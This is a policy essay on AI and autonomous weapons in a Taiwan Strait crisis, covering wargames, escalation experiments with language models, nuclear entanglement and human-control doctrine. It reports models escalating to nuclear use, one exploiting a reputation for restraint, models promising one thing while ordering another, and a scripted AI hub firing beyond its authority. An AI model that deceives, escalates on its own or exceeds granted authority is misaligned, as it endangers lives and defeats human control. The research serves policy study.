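China's attitude changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically detectable effect. This is worrying because a commander ought to give an inaccurate weapon less freedom than an accurate one. But only about 24 teams saw each level of accuracy, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

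*How AI could make wars go nuclear* gives a first-hand account of a version of the wargame played from the Chinese side in the autumn of 2025. A bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists played senior members of the Central Military Commission. A naval commander asked them for permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and fire in response to threats. The hub had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests.

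That figure could still mean many false alarms. If the hub wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless vessels, it would raise about 500 false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 contacts. All the groups kept the hub in human-in-the-loop mode, even as the crisis worsened. In the script, the hub malfunctioned anyway and fired on an American ship, killing US soldiers.

The players' caution is some evidence against the fear that the need for speed will force people to give up control. But they were playing in a conference room, and a commander whose ships are under missile attack might choose differently. The weapon's misfire was also scripted, so the games can show how people respond to such an accident but not how likely one is.

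The Chinese version also contains a practical warning that a requirement for human approval protects against a mistaken shot only if the software reliably obeys it. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, as saying that meaningful human control requires at least that a system "will not exceed the authority that it has been given".

### Language models in the players' seats

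Replacing human players with computers is an old idea. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early US military attempts to do this, in which computer models played more "rationally" than people but used nuclear weapons more often. Language models revived the idea because they can read a briefing written for people and answer in ordinary language.

A 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues drew the most attention to the risk. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each run, one language model played eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Runs began with a neutral state, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over a whole run, and they escalated in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base was the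 most aggressive, and the only one that had not been trained using human ratings of its answers. Companies normally do this training before they sell a model, so a military user would be less likely to encounter one like GPT-4-Base.

Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios, in a study that Elbaum and Panter also summarise. The results varied widely between models, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

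Neither experiment, as Elbaum and Panter describe them, compared the models with people. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison by giving three OpenAI models the same Taiwan crisis that the 214 experts had played. A single model simulated a whole team, writing out the team's discussion and then choosing the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each set-up.

The models' choices overlapped considerably with the experts'. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. But this count gives opening fire the same weight as gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, yet it was more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to use the AI weapon fully automatically. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they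 were not consistently more aggressive.

In one test, adding the president's priorities to the briefing had unexpected effects. The priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. When they were included, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have given most weight to the first priority, as the order implied they should. A staff officer who put "avoid escalation" last on such a list might still expect it to make the advice more cautious.

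The simulated discussions were a poor substitute for real ones. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated players showed a "farcical harmony", and that describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In Lin-Greenberg's games, by contrast, an officer argued against an immediate strike until his teammates overruled him. A commander who relied on a language model to simulate a staff debate would probably hear little such dissent.

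A small American experiment points to the opposite danger, that an AI team might be too cautious. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The human team gave up defending the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it sent escorts to run the Chinese blockade and told China it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down. The AI team took more measured steps, and China invaded Taiwan.

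The comparison covers only one crisis per team, so chance or the judgement of whoever played China could explain the difference. The result still illustrates that avoiding forceful moves does not necessarily control escalation, since an opponent may treat restraint as an opportunity.

### Nuclear crises between chatbots

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a set of wargames between newer models. *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026) describes them in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in a Cold War-style standoff. In each round, a model sent its opponent a diplomatic message and separately issued military orders, so it could promise one thing and do another. Nobody instructed the models to escalate or win at all costs.

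The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military targets on or near a battlefield, appeared in 20 of the games. No model surrendered or made a meaningful concession.

Claude Sonnet 4 won most of its games by building a reputation for restraint and then exploiting it. GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game when there was no deadline, but under a deadline it won most games and twice escalated to full strategic nuclear war.

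The effect of the deadline may be the most important result for a military staff. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was too cautious, and would not have seen how it behaved when time was short. Real crises often have deadlines, such as the expiry of an ultimatum or the imminent arrival of a fleet.

The high rate of nuclear use is harder to interpret. The scenario was a nuclear standoff, the list of options included nuclear weapons, and Peiris reports no human players in the same game for comparison. There were also few games, and they were split among three models and two kinds of time limit. The study does show that safety training did not stop these commercial chatbots from ordering nuclear strikes in a fictional game, but it does not establish how they would behave if an officer asked for advice in a real crisis.

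Peiris argues that developers' safety rules cover whether each action is acceptable but not where a series of actions is leading, so steps that look harmless one by one can add up to a dangerous course. This is her interpretation of Payne's wargame results and of some cases from outside wargaming, and Payne's games support only part of it. She writes that no single move was concerning by itself, but the use of a tactical nuclear weapon would surely alarm any reviewer, even in isolation.

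The argument is stronger for the moves that come before such a step. Suppose an AI adviser recommends moving the patrol boat a mile closer to the rival's coast, then adding a second boat, then letting both track nearby craft with their fire-control radars. An officer might approve each recommendation within minutes because it differs only slightly from the last. The rival would see two armed boats off its coast with their radars locked on. Armed forces can escalate in small steps like this without any AI, but when software produces recommendations quickly, an officer has less time to compare the current situation with the original one.

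### Can better instructions restrain a model?

Elbaum and Panter thought the alarm about language models was premature, and tested two simple ways to make one escalate less. They reused Rivera and colleagues' game, with eight nations and 14 days, but kept only the neutral starting point. They chose a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, because its limited safety training made it a hard test. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

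Their first method was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The second was to add fewer than 50 words to its instructions. One version of the added text summarised research on escalation. In another, the researchers told the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response. In a third, they told it to write down strategies for de-escalation. They ran each version ten times.

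| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Reflection on balancing risk added | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation added | 2.76 | −57% |

Making the model write about de-escalation before it acted helped much more than giving it information about escalation. Escalation scores still rose during the game in every version. On the last day, the average was 11.1 with the original settings and about 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. The model launched no nuclear attacks with that prompt, but it had launched only about six across all ten runs with the original settings, so this result is based on very few events.

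Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. The second limit matters a great deal for military use, because a nation that disarmed and gave up disputed territory on the first day could earn an excellent score. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 behaved passively and lost every open-ended game, so a fair test would have to measure both restraint and success.

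The large effect of a few words is also a concern. If 50 words from a careful officer can cut escalation by more than half, careless instructions could presumably increase it, and two headquarters using the same model could receive very different advice. Elbaum and Panter call restrictions on such models premature. Because they regard adoption as inevitable, they offer these methods for using the models responsibly. Lamparth and colleagues discourage using the models for real military decisions at all. The experiments do not settle the disagreement, but they suggest that a command should test and approve the exact instructions as well as the model.

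Any such approval would go out of date quickly. Developers have since released newer models than those tested in any of these experiments, including Payne's, so the results cannot show whether a current model is safer or more dangerous. Behaviour varied enough between the tested models to justify repeating the tests whenever a supplier replaces a model.

### Advice at headquarters and software in a weapon

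Software that aims a ship's gun has little in common with a language model that suggests a blockade. It does not weigh a government's reputation or bluff an opponent, so Payne's results are almost no help in predicting how the patrol boat would treat an approaching craft. The AI hub in the Hoover game has something in common with both, because it could identify targets and work out a course of action.

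Language models are more likely to affect a theatre command through its staff. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer at US European Command who feeds a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the general commanding American forces in South Korea told reporters that he regularly uses ChatGPT to help with command decisions.

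None of the language-model experiments described here tested this arrangement. The models made the decisions themselves, with no officer who could reject a bad suggestion or approve one without much thought. A more relevant game would give an AI adviser to half of the human teams and compare their decisions with those of the other half. The organizers could also plant bad advice to see how often the teams noticed it.

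An AI adviser is harder to evaluate than a weapon. Testers can show targeting software 10,000 images of boats and count its errors because they know which boats are hostile. Nobody has a similar list of crises with the correct response to each. A War on the Rocks article suggests that part of a wargame's value lies in how players reach their decisions. For AI advice, this may be more useful to record than the game's outcome, because an officer who can explain why they accepted a recommendation has at least considered it.

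## How could a conventional fight between autonomous forces endanger nuclear stability?

Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, which strategists call second-strike forces. A government that trusts these forces to survive can wait in a crisis. If a conventional war begins to destroy them, or the radars and radio links they rely on, the government may feel pressed to use them while it can. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a major conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions they did not want to make. He was writing about NATO's northern flank, near the bases of many Soviet missile submarines. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he called nuclear escalation a "natural accompaniment" of conventional fighting and argued that it could happen without an accident or a leader who preferred nuclear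 war.

### Tracking launchers and submarines

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks that survive by moving and hiding. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how drones could watch these launchers for long periods while software combined the drones' reports with other intelligence in nearly real time. Sensors at sea chokepoints, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report a missile submarine as it passed.

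An armed drone circling nearby could attack a mobile launcher before it moves far from where it was last seen. Suppose a launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just after a satellite photographs it. By the time a missile arrives 30 minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. A drone that can attack within two minutes would have to search less than 6 square kilometres, which it could do with its own camera.

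To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy nearly every launcher at once. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three would survive. Horowitz expects such odds to make an attacker hesitate. He also doubts that underwater drones will make submarines easy to find, because the drones have little power, communicate poorly through water and would be needed in very large numbers.

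The defender may find the same odds much less reassuring. According to *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018), China and Russia worry that American missile defences could intercept whatever survived a first attack. A defender may also misjudge an attacker's target, because a government often cannot tell whether a rival's anti-submarine force is hunting its attack submarines, which threaten ships, or its missile submarines. Acton and colleagues thought this risk could be particularly acute with uncrewed underwater vehicles, because a navy can use them more aggressively without endangering a crew.

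### Equipment that serves both kinds of war

Many systems support both nuclear and conventional forces, which is one form of what specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites can detect a nuclear attack and also alert defences against conventional missiles. Russian radars that watch for nuclear missiles also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect its satellites. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

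Acton observed in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, even those in space or far from the likely battlefield. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he called conventional strikes on these systems "incidental attacks", because the attacker wants only to win the conventional war but also weakens the victim's control of its nuclear forces. He wrote that in a war over the Baltic states, for example, the United States would probably strike command sites deep inside Russia to buy time for reinforcements, because NATO has few troops there.

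The United States could misread such attacks too. China might disable American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences, and Washington might take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Even if it didn't, it might fear losing the sensors it would later need to find and destroy enemy nuclear missiles, and so act early. In 2018 the US government threatened possible nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems. Acton considered the threat disproportionate and thought rivals might dismiss it as bluster.

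Separating nuclear from conventional systems would remove some of this ambiguity, but China may not want to separate them, because the mixture helps deter attacks on its conventional missiles. Separation can also make a deliberate attack more tempting, since the attacker knows what it is hitting. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) offers hypotheses, based on network theory rather than measurements, about which danger would be greatest in each kind of network.

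| Nuclear network | A few large hubs | Many small, well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

### How obedient drones could destroy nuclear weapons

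Suppose the dispute over the strait has become a conventional war, and a nuclear-armed rival has sunk a destroyer with a missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. The theatre commander orders attack drones to destroy launchers for that missile within 200 kilometres of the coast for the next 12 hours. Two other orders allow drones to jam military radio links in the same area and attack any radar helping the rival to target the fleet's satellites.

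| Minute | What the drones do | Why their orders allow it | What the rival's leaders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jam the radio links around a missile brigade | The links carry orders for attacks on the fleet | A brigade with nuclear missiles stops answering |
| 6 | Destroy four launchers | The type, place and time are all correct | Four launchers are gone, two of them with nuclear warheads |
| 15 | Destroy a radar | It was tracking the fleet's satellites | A radar that also warns of nuclear attack goes dark |

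The rival's leaders now fear for the rest of their nuclear force and send the remaining missiles out of their bases to hide. Analysts on the other side see nuclear missiles moving and must judge whether the rival is protecting them or preparing to fire. Acton and colleagues warned that the United States could mistake this kind of dispersal for preparation for nuclear use, and escalate further.

The drones all worked correctly but still crossed a nuclear threshold at minute six. Nobody had marked that threshold in their orders because nuclear and conventional launchers looked alike from outside. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton said that destroying nuclear-armed DF-26s in the belief that they were conventional would be "extremely escalatory" from China's perspective. A list of forbidden targets could protect the radar, because its position is known, but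 not a launcher if nobody can tell which type of warhead it carries.

A human pilot could make the same mistake, but if the pilot had to report each attack before making another, the staff could notice after the first launcher that the brigade might have nuclear weapons. The drones destroyed four launchers before anyone could ask whether it did. If different staffs had written the three orders, perhaps nobody would have considered how the jamming, the attack on the launchers and the loss of the radar would look together.

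The sequence ends in an alert, which is still several decisions away from nuclear use. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, but foreign experts are less sure that it would hold if conventional weapons were destroying China's nuclear forces. Johnson's second fictional scenario does end in nuclear use. An American ship's AI mistakes a reconnaissance swarm for an attack and destroys several Chinese drones. China then follows its own AI's recommendation and retaliates with a limited nuclear demonstration before its officers fully understand what has happened. That ending requires a state to have given software a role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to do so.

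### When conventional losses come too fast

Leaders may also give up some control over nuclear weapons because they expect to lose a conventional war within hours. Horowitz explains that they may fear having no time for a reasoned nuclear decision, or being killed before they can make one. They could adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or delegate launch authority to field commanders in advance, under certain conditions.

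Both measures make retaliation more certain but also make mistakes more likely. If ten commanders each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly launching during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 1 per cent. Launch on warning also makes attacks on shared radars more dangerous, because a government that has lost its radar must decide whether to fire without knowing if missiles are coming. In 2019 Acton thought China was considering launch on warning, probably only for use in a crisis.

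There are good reasons to doubt that leaders would go this far. They generally want to keep their options open, and nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. Better software might also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to check the warning. But Horowitz concedes that conventional attacks could put nuclear forces at risk if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

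### Which states would take the risk?

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to accept unreliable automation in its nuclear forces depends mainly on how confident it is that those forces would survive a first strike. A state that could retaliate anyway has little reason to accept it, but one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders has more to gain from a system that can respond without its leaders.

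Suppose, for illustration, that automation adds a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch. A state that already has a 99 per cent chance of being able to retaliate can raise that chance by at most one percentage point. A state with a 50 per cent chance might raise it to 90 per cent, and could decide that the 40-point gain was worth the danger.

Horowitz suggests that confidence may explain why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the B-21, particularly because of its nuclear role. Russia has weaker conventional forces than the United States and has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo that Putin described in 2018. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also be more tempted than the United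 States.

He adds that the type of government matters. A dictator may be reluctant to hand power to a machine, but may also prefer software to officers who could refuse an order. The state of the technology matters too, and the riskiest time is when a system seems good enough to deploy but still has serious faults.

The evidence is thin, as Horowitz acknowledges. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system fits his argument best, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so it presumably built Perimeter to guard against losing its leaders. A state's confidence that it can retaliate therefore depends on its command links as well as on the number of missiles that would survive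 an attack.

A more recent example is North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, which Schneider quotes. It allows a nuclear strike if a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". It also provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces, though this may mean that people carry out orders given in advance rather than that a machine launches by itself.

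If Horowitz is right, each launcher that drones destroy in a theatre campaign lowers the rival's confidence and gives it more reason to delegate or automate launch decisions for the rest.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear forces

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people respond when they cannot trust their nuclear command system. They ran a three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 15 per cent of the players described themselves as cyber experts and 16 per cent as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

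The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither. Every team wrote a plan for a limited crisis. Nearly all then wrote another for a full invasion, in which the neighbour was considering using nuclear weapons first.

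| Condition | Nuclear alert, limited crisis | Used own cyber weapon, invasion | Used nuclear weapons, invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

Vulnerability did not lead teams to fire first. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent said it encouraged nuclear restraint in the limited crisis, and 48 per cent said it did so after the invasion. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

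But vulnerability did lead some teams to delegate or automate. One gave lower commanders authority to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour so. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" chose delegation or automation, but they give examples rather than a count, so the game shows that people will consider such plans but not how often.

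The cyber weapon had a clearer effect. Every team that used nuclear weapons had it. If roughly half the teams had the cyber weapon and about ten used nuclear weapons, the probability that all ten had it by chance is less than 1 in 500. The gap in alerts during the limited crisis is much less certain, because each group had only about 29 teams. After the invasion, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on a cyber attack, often combined with air strikes or other attacks. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon still included one in their plans.

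These results support part of Horowitz's argument, since some teams that doubted their command system did turn to automation. They also show that confidence can be dangerous. Although a state can wait if it trusts its own nuclear forces, it may be tempted to attack the enemy's if it thinks it can disable them.

The researchers blamed overconfidence in the cyber weapon, but its popularity was partly due to the briefing, which told teams that it had a high probability of success. The researchers had deliberately made the weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be. Teams also faced no live opponent, so nobody who announced an automatic response had to deal with an opponent's reaction.

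### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the nearest real test of this risk. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2026 collection on new technologies and strategic stability, found that the use of these technologies on the battlefield in Ukraine had not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. Drones have struck parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones reportedly damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. On 1 June 2025 drones launched from trucks destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons at several Russian air bases. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to either attack.

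This suggests that a nuclear power can absorb some attacks on its nuclear forces without losing control of a war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to see the attacks as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The attacks also left most of Russia's missiles and submarines untouched. Moscow would be far more alarmed if American drones did the same damage during a war with Russia.

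Acton and colleagues write that few people in China or Russia regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They argue that this increases the danger, because leaders who dismiss the risk do less to prevent it and are more likely to read an ambiguous attack as deliberate.

### Promises to keep people in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep people in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise in a UN paper that year, without mentioning AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan describes this consensus as nonbinding. A clause in the Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would write part of the American policy into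 law by keeping AI out of launch decisions.

All of these texts concern decisions about nuclear weapons, and people would still have made those decisions throughout the sequence over the missile brigade. The drones carried conventional weapons and attacked for conventional reasons, so they could destroy nuclear missiles without breaking any of the promises. An underwater drone could also trail a missile submarine, or a program could disable a shared communications network, without breaking them.

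The word "informing" broadens the American promise of 2022 the most. It could cover software in an early-warning centre, but much of what a president learns in a crisis comes from ordinary military sensors and intelligence reports. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and a vast number of other networks and sensors feed into such systems or could. Leaders might therefore rely on an AI's assessment without knowing it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

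A state that trusts its second-strike forces loses almost nothing by promising not to automate nuclear launch. Agreeing to keep its conventional drones away from a rival's missile brigades would be a much greater sacrifice, because those same brigades may be sinking its ships.

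## Which decisions should a theatre doctrine leave to machines, and which to people?

Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons do not settle who makes other decisions, such as whether a drone may attack a launcher that might carry a nuclear warhead. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested that governments stop looking for an exact line between automation and autonomy. They thought governments would make more progress by asking what kinds and levels of human control weapons should have. Several proposals do this, but each has problems in a crisis like the one over the strait.

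### Extending weapons control status

Air-defence units already use the settings "hold", "tight" and "free" to control how readily they may fire. Will Thibeau, whom Blaze Media identifies as a programme director at the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, wants to extend these settings to all autonomous weapons. In The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, he argues that the responsible commander should choose the setting, and that the most permissive ones should be available only where targets are easy to tell from bystanders. He would allow "tight" or "free" against warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, but would require a person to authorise each attack in downtown Tehran.

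Troops already know these terms, and Thibeau points out that a status is "a decision with a name and an owner". But his test measures how sure a force can be about what a target is, not how the rival would see its destruction. The rival coastguard ship that the patrol boat sank was correctly identified. Because coastguard ships are large and clearly marked, the test would favour a permissive setting for them, even though they are among the targets whose destruction is most likely to start a war.

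Human crews under "hold" may still fire in self-defence. If a navy applied the same rule to an uncrewed boat, the software would have to judge whether the boat was under attack, even at the strictest setting. Doctrine would have to add that a boat with nobody aboard has no right of self-defence.

### Grading people's involvement by level of autonomy

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), by two researchers at the US National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, describes five levels of machine autonomy. At level 1, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. At level 3, the system carries out limited tasks while a person supervises and can intervene. At level 5, it directs itself in complex surroundings, and people control it only beforehand, through testing and doctrinal limits. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission and its risks,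 and a person would have to approve any step across a defined escalation threshold.

That last requirement comes closer to escalation control than anything in Directive 3000.09. But it covers only thresholds that someone has already defined, and some of the most dangerous ones form during a conflict.

The level of autonomy is also a poor predictor of how serious an error would be. A destroyer's fully automatic defences rank high on the scale but may only shoot down missiles, while a level 1 planning tool could widen a war far more if a staff followed its recommendation to bomb a mainland radar.

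The model works poorly when decisions must be made quickly, as in missile defence. An earlier version, in Annett and Giordano's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), gave machines more latitude to sort sensor data but required a person to approve each target and engagement. If eight sea-skimming missiles arrive together 90 seconds after a ship detects them, one officer has about 11 seconds to approve each engagement, and less after allowing for the interceptors' flight. Annett and Giordano accept that approval takes time but argue that the delay allows better judgement about proportionality and harm to bystanders. Their argument is convincing for the coastguard ship but not for missile defence, because an officer has very little to judge about an incoming missile.

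By May 2026 they had shifted their emphasis, arguing in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval of the final strike comes too late, because software will already have positioned forces and ranked targets. They proposed building the commander's intent into the software. They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, *A*(ƒ), with lasting elements such as policy limits at low frequencies and quick reactions at high ones. A weighting function, *W*(ƒ), strengthens or weakens each part to produce the actual behaviour, *S*(ƒ). In a crisis, a commander could turn down the quick reactions so that a boat that normally chases intruders would mostly hold its position.

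This could work well for behaviour such as how closely to follow another vessel. The scheme also includes fixed constraints, and limits on escalation would belong there, because a low weight makes an act less likely without ruling it out.

### Judging by mission, place and human life

Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging human control by three factors: time, geography and discernment. The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, shows why surroundings matter. It was anchored in deep water, where it listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, considered the risk of an unintended attack extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarines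 would know where the mines were.

LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Like CAPTOR, it attacked only what matched a stored description. The Pentagon accepted this method in an empty sea but considered it too risky over land. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended attacks, especially if the search area or duration grew.

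Yet either weapon could have worked perfectly and still destroyed nuclear missiles, aboard a submarine or on a launcher. A test based on surroundings helps a commander predict whether a weapon will hit the right kind of target, but not whether hitting it would cross an escalation threshold.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts human life first. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people, and it wants other autonomous weapons to be effectively supervised and able to be switched off in time. A doctrine that goes further and requires a person to approve every attack that may kill would be hard to apply to the American CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of armoured vehicles. Each warhead selects its own vehicle within seconds, and Work calculates that approving every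 hit would take 40 operators.

The rule's effect also depends on whether the crew of a tank or ship counts as the target. If the rule covers only weapons aimed at people as such, a machine could choose to sink a ship with 200 sailors aboard. A person would have to approve that attack if the rule covered every attack likely to kill. Work's principle is that people must start any sequence of actions that may end in a death, after which machines may finish it. For escalation control, this makes sense when a person has chosen a particular ship or column of tanks. But Work would also accept a person's decision to activate a weapon that then finds its own targets, which could mean approving attacks on "any warship" for a month.

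### Four questions about the response

The proposals can be combined by asking about the response itself:

1. Can the effect be undone?
2. Could it kill people?
3. Does it leave the domain or area of the original attack?
4. Is there time to ask?

In peacetime or a crisis, national leaders decide on any response that is likely to kill or that goes beyond the original domain or area. The theatre commander decides on other responses that cannot be undone, and the local commander decides on the rest. If there is no time to ask, a local commander or a machine may act, but only if the response is unlikely to kill and stays within the original domain and area. Otherwise the force holds that response until it can ask. In open war, national leaders have already accepted that people will die, so local commanders decide on responses within the area, and the theatre commander decides on those that go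 beyond it.

Suppose the rival jams patrol boats in the strait, flies drones over warships and keeps anti-ship missiles on the mainland. In the crisis phase, there have been seizures and near collisions, but nobody has died. In open war, national leaders have declared the rival's forces hostile. The doctrine should divide decisions about six responses between machines and people roughly as follows.

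| Response | Can it be undone? | Could it kill? | Does it leave the domain or area? | Is there time to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam a drone | Mostly | Unlikely | No, if aimed at the drone's own link | Often not |
| Intercept a missile | No | Only after a mistake | No | No |
| Sink an uncrewed boat | No | Only after a mistake | No | Usually |
| Fire on a crewed ship | No | Yes | No | Usually |
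| Disable an air-defence network by cyber means | Often | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Strike a launcher on the mainland | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps half an hour |

Applying the rules gives the following allocation. It is an illustration, and another staff could reasonably fill in several cells differently.

| Response | Peacetime | Crisis | Open war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam a drone | Local commander | Machine under standing orders | Machine under standing orders |
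| Intercept a missile | Local commander | Machine under standing orders | Machine under standing orders |
| Sink an uncrewed boat | Theatre commander | Theatre commander | Local commander |
| Fire on a crewed ship | National leaders | National leaders | Local commander |
| Disable an air-defence network by cyber means | National leaders | National leaders | Theatre commander |
| Strike a launcher on the mainland | National leaders | National leaders | Theatre commander |

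"Local commander" means that a person chooses the particular target, or a group of targets now in view. "Machine under standing orders" means that software may respond to anything that fits a description a commander approved earlier. In every column, captains may still defend their crews against an imminent attack, but that right does not extend to the software on an uncrewed boat.

In peacetime, a person should approve even jamming and interception, because real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false. 90 seconds is also enough for a prepared officer to approve a shot at one missile.

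### The cells most open to dispute

In a crisis, a ship that jams an approaching drone may cut off the operator who could have called the drone back. But a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in a minute, and waiting for the crew to decide could get people killed. A sensible standing order would let the machine jam only drones that are within 3 kilometres and heading for the ship, using a narrow beam for a few minutes at most. The crew has time to decide whether to jam a drone circling further out.

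**Interception in a crisis.** Patriot batteries in 2003, and later USS *Gettysburg*, shot down friendly aircraft they had mistaken for missiles. The description of targets that a machine may fire on without further approval therefore has to be narrow, for example an object below 30 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and heading for the ship. Airliners do not fly like that, and fighters seldom do. A missile diving from high altitude would not fit the description, so the captain would have to approve that shot and might be too late. If the rival has many such missiles, the theatre commander may need to approve a second description and accept more risk to aircraft.

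**Firing on a crewed ship in a crisis.** Politicians know more than a theatre commander about what their government is prepared to fight over, though the commander often knows more about the ship's movements in the strait. Captains can already defend their crews, so this cell covers only ships that are not about to attack, and an hour's delay will rarely do much harm.

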